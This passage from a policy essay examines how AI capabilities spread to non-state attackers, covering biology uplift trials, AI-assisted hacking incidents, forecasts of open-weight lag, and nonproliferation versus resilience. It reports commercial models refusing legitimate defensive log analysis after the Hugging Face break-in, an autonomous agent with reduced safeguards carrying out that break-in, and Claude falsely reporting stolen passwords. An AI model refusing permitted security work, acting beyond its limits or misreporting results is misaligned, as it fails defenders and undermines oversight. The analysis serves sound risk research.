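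AI seems to have helped more with individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

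Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Videos evidently supplied some of the tacit knowledge, leaving less for AI to add.

The two trials' results probably differ so much because a model can do nearly all of a written task by itself, while in a laboratory a person has to do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Smaller trials are harder to interpret. Before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for the largest version. But according to Zhang and colleagues, earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

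These results all concern 2025 models, which the best open-weight models have since matched. A new laboratory trial with models from late 2026 might well find a larger effect.

### What volunteers can't show about a determined group

The laboratory participants were given equipment and materials and could work openly. A terrorist group would have to get its own equipment and materials and work in secret, so in that respect the trial understates the difficulty.

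In other respects, the study makes the work look harder than it is. The participants worked alone, could not ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks. A group can recruit trained people, let them learn from each other and keep trying for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

A group also doesn't need every member to succeed. Nine of the 153 participants (5.9%) finished the core tasks, so if 20 such people worked independently, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would finish. The average novice's uplift may therefore matter less than the uplift for the group's best member, and neither trial measured how much AI helps a trained biologist. Someone who finished the laboratory tasks would still be far from having a weapon.

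### Two attackers who used Claude

Evidence on hacking comes mostly from real attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic thought this would previously have taken a team.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying operation against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have obtained working passwords, so the attackers had to check its results.

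The extortion case is better evidence of uplift than the state hacking campaign. The state team could probably have carried out its campaign without AI, so Claude mainly saved it labour. But nobody knows what the extortionist could have done without Claude, and the case does not show that a complete beginner could do the same.

The two cases also became known within months of each other, and both attackers used a product that anyone could buy, so there was no long period when only states could use AI this way. Anthropic could monitor both attackers and close their accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do, so public case studies probably overrepresent closed models.

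### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. But on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The hacking tools were originally meant for companies to test their own defences.

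The rise in attacks was hard to see at first. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws being found. Victims may have been slow to report attacks, and many attackers may have got in without exploiting a newly found flaw, for example by using a forgotten access key.

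The NCSC noted, however, that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency also judged that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want.

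This qualification applies to attacks up to November and may not hold for long. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaws.

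The FBI put more emphasis on new attackers. Its 13 November notice, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes Artex, an open-source tool that uses AI models to automate break-ins. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once.

The FBI and the NCSC could both be right, because the NCSC is comparing the tools with what a typical attacker can already do. A tool that adds nothing to an experienced criminal's skills could still enable many other people to commit crimes. But most of the attackers haven't been identified, so it is hard to tell how many were beginners.

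Artex has spread much as PGP did. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but other people had already copied and modified it, and there is also a commercial edition. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to companies testing their own networks.

The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. The clearest criminal case is a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which thieves took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. For most other attacks, no public evidence shows which kind of group was responsible.

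On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which says that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a presidential order tells agencies to use the term. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

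The rise began within weeks of the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, so the two may be linked. But the FBI dates the first malicious use of Artex to August or earlier, and an older model may be good enough to find years-old weaknesses.

### Japan's breach reports

The most useful count comes from Japan, where businesses must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. September had 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The rate therefore rose about fivefold, from 10 reports a day in September to 52 a day in the first 16 days of October.

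The increase began before October and accelerated sharply that month. From April to September, the commission received 1,264 reports, slightly more than in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

These figures count reports, and the number of separate attacks may be lower, because a break-in at one cloud provider may require several of its customers to each report a breach. A report also shows when a company discovered a breach, which may be long after it happened. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

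The commission's figures do not show how many of the 830 reports involved AI, or how much of the rise AI caused. Nippon.com says only that people think AI tools helped with many of the breaches. AI is a plausible cause, given what British and American agencies were seeing at the same time.

### Skills from war zones and state sponsors

Downloading a model does not give a group the practical experience needed to carry out an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, examines whether groups could get that experience from wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly. Fighters travel to such wars to learn, and governments train and equip their proxies there.

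The paper divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. It then uses British intelligence's probability scale to judge how likely each of these is to increase. On that scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50%, "likely" 55 to 75% and "highly likely" 80 to 90%.

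| Route | When | More attempts | Higher chance of success | More damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones and sponsors | Near term | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| | As AI advances | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| Planning attacks with AI | Near term | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| | As AI advances | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
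| Using AI to coordinate groups | As AI advances | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

These judgements estimate how likely an increase is but not how large, so a "highly likely" increase could still be tiny. They also assume that the groups get access to sufficiently capable AI, and the paper does not forecast when that will happen. Its three authors have moderate confidence in their judgements about the first two routes and the least in the third, which has no historical precedent.

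Research on Western jihadists who fought abroad gives the first route some support. At most one in nine came home and joined a plot, but plots involving these veterans were more likely to kill people. This fits the judgement that war experience makes attacks more likely to succeed but doesn't lead many more people to attempt them.

Groups can also improve without such training. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before the first reports that cartel members had gone to Ukraine to learn.

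So far, only human skill is known to have spread this way. The near-term rating of "likely" for success therefore rests on conventional training and would be much the same without AI. The most concrete way this could change is through software that Ukrainian units were using by 2025, which lets one person pick a target and a group of drones coordinate the strike. A sponsor that passed on such software would be giving its proxy a finished product, like the Stinger missile.

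AI could help plotters by answering their follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without the risk that the mentor is an informant. Several attackers in 2025, including the bomber of a clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used AI while planning. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a review from September 2025 that found no public case in which AI gave terrorists something they could not easily have got elsewhere. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which is another reason to doubt that information is the main obstacle.

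### Where the experiments and incidents agree and clash

In both the experiments and the incident reports, AI helps most when the whole task can be done on a computer. With AI, novices did much better on written biology tasks but little or no better at completing the laboratory work. The clearest rise in real misuse has been in hacking, which requires no laboratory work.

They also agree that unskilled users can leave much of a model's capability unused. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than with a novice. Tools like Artex hand more of the work to the model, so the user no longer needs to know what to ask at each step. This may be why the marked rise came with automated tools, nearly four years after chatbots became widely available.

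Experiments and incident reports differ most in biology. Novices using AI could already outscore experts on some tests in 2025, but no known biological attack has followed. One explanation, suggested by the laboratory trial, is that people can't easily turn good answers into working experiments. Another is that very few groups want to try, as with earlier biological weapons.

Similarly, in hacking, openly available models can build new exploits in tests, but the attacks the NCSC described relied on old weaknesses. Attackers may lack the skill to get more out of the models, or they may not need to while so many easy targets remain. If they don't need to, fixing the old weaknesses could push them to start using a capability they already have.

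## What the historical pattern predicts for frontier AI

States mostly kept their lead over non-state groups for years or decades, while open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by months. Forecasters could use either lag to estimate when a dangerous AI capability will become widely available. They could also estimate when falling training costs will come within a group's budget.

### Three forecasts for one capability

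In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can build complete software exploits without human help. That August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can do the same. The table shows when each method would have predicted that anyone could download such a model.

| Method | Wait | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Past lags, all 13 cases | About 12 years | 2038 |
| Past lags, the 3 exploits only | About 2 years | 2028 |
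| Falling cost, developer with a tenth of the leader's budget | 13 to 18 months | May to October 2027 |
| Falling cost, group with a thousandth of it | 3.1 to 4.6 years | 2029 to 2030 |
| Measured model lags | 3 to 10 months | July 2026 to February 2027 |
| What happened | Under 5 months | August 2026 |

The 12-year figure is the median of the thirteen lags from first state use to first hostile use. Counting only the exploits lowers the median to about two years. There is no neutral way to choose between the two lists, so a forecaster has to decide in advance whether a hacking model is more like software or more like a weapon.

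The cost estimates assume that each year training becomes three to six times as efficient and the price of hardware falls by a factor of 1.5, so the total cost falls 4.5- to 9-fold. These rates may not last. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists the future cost of training and running frontier models among the unknowns that determine how fast AI capabilities spread.

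The forecast based on measured lags runs from three months (Epoch AI's average for general ability) to ten months (the top of the AI Security Institute's range for hacking in 2025). It is the only forecast in the table that includes the true date. But one success is weak evidence for a method. The date also depends on how strictly we define the capability, since GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview on broader measures of hacking.

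### Why the forecasts disagree

Most of the historical lags include a period of secrecy. For years nobody outside the NSA knew that EternalBlue existed, so nobody could set out to copy it. AI companies usually announce what a new model can do, so their rivals know what to aim for. The historical list also includes missiles and satellites, which take factories to make, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file. For both reasons, 12 years is probably much too long a forecast for access to a model.

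The cost method estimates when a group could afford to train a model itself, but nearly all the groups in the historical cases started with something someone else had made. Measured model lags fit that pattern better because they record how soon another developer builds an equivalent model and gives it away.

Measured lags will stay short only if a few companies keep publishing their models' weights. If Z.ai, Moonshot and their competitors stopped, a group that could not steal a model would have to wait until it could afford to train one, and the cost method would then give the better estimate of the lag.

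None of the three methods forecasts when harm will follow. Criminals used published exploits within days, but militants first used one-metre satellite images about seven years after the images went on sale. AI hacking seems likely to spread at a speed closer to that of the exploits. AI-assisted attacks rose within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, though the model may not have been the cause. Biological attacks could take far longer, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill.

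Governments and companies are already planning on a timescale of months. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* covers a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter saying organisations had only months to prepare. Some of the signatories sell security products, which gives them a reason to sound urgent, but the rise in attacks began soon after the letter.

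### The case for cryptography as the precedent

Of the past cases, cryptography looks most like AI. Before the 1970s, serious work on ciphers required special machines or mainframe computers that cost millions of dollars, so a government could track most of the people doing it. As computers got cheaper, academics could design and test their own ciphers, and later anyone could run one at home. The internet then spread encryption programs across borders faster than export controls could stop them.

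Like cryptography, AI models are expensive to develop, almost free to copy and useful to ordinary businesses, and the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling. If these traits made controls on cryptography fail, they should make controls on AI models fail too, unless governments intervene much more forcefully. The companies with the most computing power will usually discover a dangerous capability first. Governments can then see the danger while few others can afford to reproduce the capability, but only until costs fall.

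Falling costs also make theft more likely. When the cost of training a dangerous model falls from $100 million to $1 million, the number of companies with one worth stealing grows from a few to many, and most of them will have weaker security than the leaders. A thief needs to succeed against only one of them, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

This argument overstates the role of cheap computers in ending the government's monopoly on cryptography. Academics published public-key encryption while it was still too slow for ordinary machines. Cheap computers made PGP, the free encryption program, practical years later, but they don't explain why the secret came out when it did. For AI, this suggests that secrecy about training methods may delay other developers less than a lack of chips does, since several well-funded laboratories are working on the same problems.

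### Where the analogy breaks down

Companies build frontier AI and normally want to sell it as soon as possible, so there is usually no long period in which only a government has the capability. Past lags should therefore overestimate how long AI capabilities take to spread. But a company can choose to hold a capability back. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026 but at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

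Developers can also cut off customers' access to a closed model, whereas nobody could withdraw PGP once it was released. The spread of cryptography is therefore a good analogy for the spread of AI capabilities only once someone has published the weights of a comparable model.

Company control can also hinder defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes what happened in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

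OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. So keeping a model inside a company does not guarantee that it stays under control. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary commercial models, whose safeguards were strict enough to hinder the defenders.

The analogy is also poor for biology. A cipher is complete once a programmer has written it, but someone with a correct answer about a virus still has months of laboratory work to do. In the one large laboratory trial of novices, AI did not clearly help them complete that work. If this remains true of newer models, anyone could download the answers, but very few people could use them.

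The most important difference may be that strong encryption mainly protects people. When it spread, governments lost some ability to read messages, and everyone else gained security. AI hacking tools help both attackers and defenders, and an AI that breaks ciphers would undo the security that encryption provides. The closer precedent for such a tool is differential cryptanalysis, the codebreaking method that IBM and the NSA kept secret from about 1974.

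In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest a more hopeful comparison, with automated tools for finding software flaws. Tools such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long been better at this than any unaided person. They were free to download, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test.

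Fuzzers are a good precedent for AI that finds flaws but a weaker one for AI that exploits them. A fuzzer shows that a program fails, and a skilled person must then turn that failure into an exploit. GLM-5.3 can also build the exploit. Defenders gain less from this ability, because they can often fix a flaw without building an exploit for it.

### Two companies find the weaknesses first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models over the previous few months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when.

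The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. The public has few details with which to check these claims. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

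Fifty years ago, British and American intelligence agencies made discoveries like these and tried to keep them secret. This time two companies appear to have made them first and told a government, though the NSA could have secretly known about the same weaknesses for years, as GCHQ had known about public-key encryption.

Anthropic publishes some such work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview and published in July. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects a system in current use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

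The December findings may not stay secret for about 16 years, as IBM's did, because more people are probably looking. This time two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Everyone else also knows from their announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

The measured lag between closed models and open-weight models of equal skill gives a rough estimate of how long defenders have. For hacking, that lag has recently been four to seven months. If the companies began selling these models in, hypothetically, January 2027, an open-weight model with the same skill would arrive between May and August. The companies expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. Defenders could have more time than this estimate suggests, because this kind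 of mathematics may spread more slowly than ordinary hacking skill, or less, because a rival laboratory could find the weaknesses without publishing a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI originally planned to take several more years to replace the old cryptography. Most other organisations have fewer engineers and less money, so many will probably still be using it when others learn how to attack it. Replacing it also cannot protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and may later be able to read.

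The American government seems to expect the capability to spread. On 2 December its three main bodies for cybersecurity policy, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, said that widespread use of such AI, including by criminals, is inevitable. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography.

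The two companies oppose limits on such research. They argue that other countries' laboratories would find the same weaknesses anyway, and that early discovery gives defenders time. They have a commercial reason to argue this whether or not it is true, since limits would restrict their business, but the history of public-key encryption supports them. Their argument does not extend to publishing everything they find, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

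### Nonproliferation, adaptation buffers and resilience

Governments could try to prevent the spread of dangerous AI, use the time before it happens, or make society better able to cope afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for prevention, or *nonproliferation*, which means keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments restrict uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

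One proposal is for governments to track advanced chips, stop smugglers, and protect the weights of leading models from theft. AI companies would also build safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for known pathogens. Rival governments could cooperate on this, because none of them wants terrorists to have such tools.

The history of nuclear weapons supports controls on physical inputs, since control of fissile material best explains why no non-state group has a bomb. Training a leading AI model also requires a scarce physical input, advanced chips, which few companies can assemble in sufficient numbers. If a single attack could kill a very large number of people, delaying non-state groups' access to the capability by even a year would be worth a great deal.

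The comparison with uranium is weakest once someone has trained a model, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it, and a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep control without restricting open-weight models and deciding what researchers may publish. They also expect each new technology to lead to demands for similar powers, whereas the nuclear rules did not need rebuilding every few years.

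These objections are strong against permanent nonproliferation but weaker against a short delay. Toner supports some delay, because it lengthens the adaptation buffer before a capability is widely available. She thinks many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position. Better forecasts would also give defenders more time by letting them start preparing before a capability fully exists.

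Her suggestions for that time include training the operators of power and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and preparing to make vaccines quickly. She offers these as examples rather than expert recommendations. Most would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat developed slowly.

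The main problem is that the buffer may be too short. A hospital can't replace its computer systems in four to seven months. About 30% of the flaws that VulnCheck counted as first exploited in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year, so even long warnings often go unused. Toner accepts that her approach could fail if several threats arrived at once, the adaptations proved too difficult, or a new technique suddenly made already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

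Kapoor and Narayanan put most weight on *resilience*, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Defenders can build it without knowing which model an attacker will use, and it still helps after a capability has spread. They point to the early internet, when worms that copied themselves between computers caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers responded by improving their products and paying people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers.

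They oppose what they call *extraordinary intervention*, which has three signs: the government acts before harm has occurred, places the burden on people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure that shows more of these signs needs a stronger justification. By this standard, they consider chip export controls modest, and they think testing models before release could usefully give defenders more time.

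In biology, companies that make DNA could screen orders better, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures would strengthen defenses at the steps that come after someone has obtained information from a model. This fits the evidence from Aum Shinrikyo and the laboratory trial, where the practical steps were the hard part.

Their essay also explains why governments have done so little of this. Resilience requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together for years, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. The best objection to relying on resilience is that it depends on governments becoming better at ordinary policymaking, so it may fail for the same reasons they have neglected it so far.

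The early internet is also an optimistic comparison, because it could recover from its worst attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that teenagers could take major websites offline. Learning from attacks is much less effective when the first successful one could start an epidemic. Delay is therefore most valuable for biology. Hacking capability has already spread, so resilience is most valuable there.

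### Whom withholding delays

A company that withholds a model delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A well-funded attacker might steal the model, use a foreign one or train a copy on its answers. A small hospital is unlikely to do any of these, so withholding could delay the defender longer than the attacker. Commey builds a mathematical model to show when this happens.

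Suppose attackers and defenders are each waiting for an adequate substitute, and their chance of getting one in any month doesn't depend on how long they have waited. If attackers get one at rate a and defenders at rate d, their average waits are 1/a and 1/d.

The chance that neither group has a substitute after time t is e^(−(a+d)t). Multiplying this by a, the attackers' rate, and adding up over all possible times gives the chance that the attackers are first:

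a / (a + d)

In an invented example where attackers wait 6 months on average and defenders 18, a is 2 per year and d is two-thirds per year, so attackers are first 75% of the time. When they are, defenders still wait another 18 months on average, because their monthly chance stays the same however long they have already waited. Commey's starting values, also illustrative, are average waits of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 for defenders, which put attackers first 58% of the time.

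The same waits imply that after a year without a public release, the attackers would still lack a substitute 14% of the time and the defenders 51% of the time. An immediate release would therefore give the defenders nearly four times as much extra access. This is an argument for releasing the model if it is equally useful to both groups.

But the 75% figure leaves out attackers who would never find a substitute. Someone with little money or skill may have almost no access to a model while a company withholds it, and full access once anyone can download it. There may be many such people, so releasing the model could increase the total number of attacks even if it helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers.

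A company can also give selected defenders an early copy, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Early access protects systems only if the defenders fix them before attackers get a substitute and before any public release. Suppose the early period lasts five months and attackers again wait six months on average. If defenders take about five months on average to deploy their fixes, they finish in time in 47% of cases. If they take a year, the figure drops to 24%, and a longer early period would help little, since even an unlimited one would raise it only to 33%.

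Commey also compares policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions about costs, benefits and waiting times. Releasing the weights with safeguards does best in 43.6% of them. Giving defenders a head start does best in 31.3%, keeping the model under company control in 18.3%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, company control does best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as release with safeguards.

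The assumption that the two groups' waits are independent is also doubtful. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders got access on the same day, and one such release can matter more than all of their separate efforts. The chance of getting a substitute isn't constant either, since it jumps with each new open-weight model. If most substitutes come from public releases, the two groups will often get them at the same time, and how quickly each group can put a model to use will matter more than who finds one first.

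Nobody has measured how quickly attackers and defenders start using new AI capabilities. The four-to-seven-month lag in hacking is the gap between the release dates of models with similar scores, so it does not show when a particular criminal gang or hospital can use one. Commey recommends that companies record who gets early access, how soon those users deploy protection, and how often safeguards block legitimate security work. Without such records, a company cannot show that early access made its users better protected.
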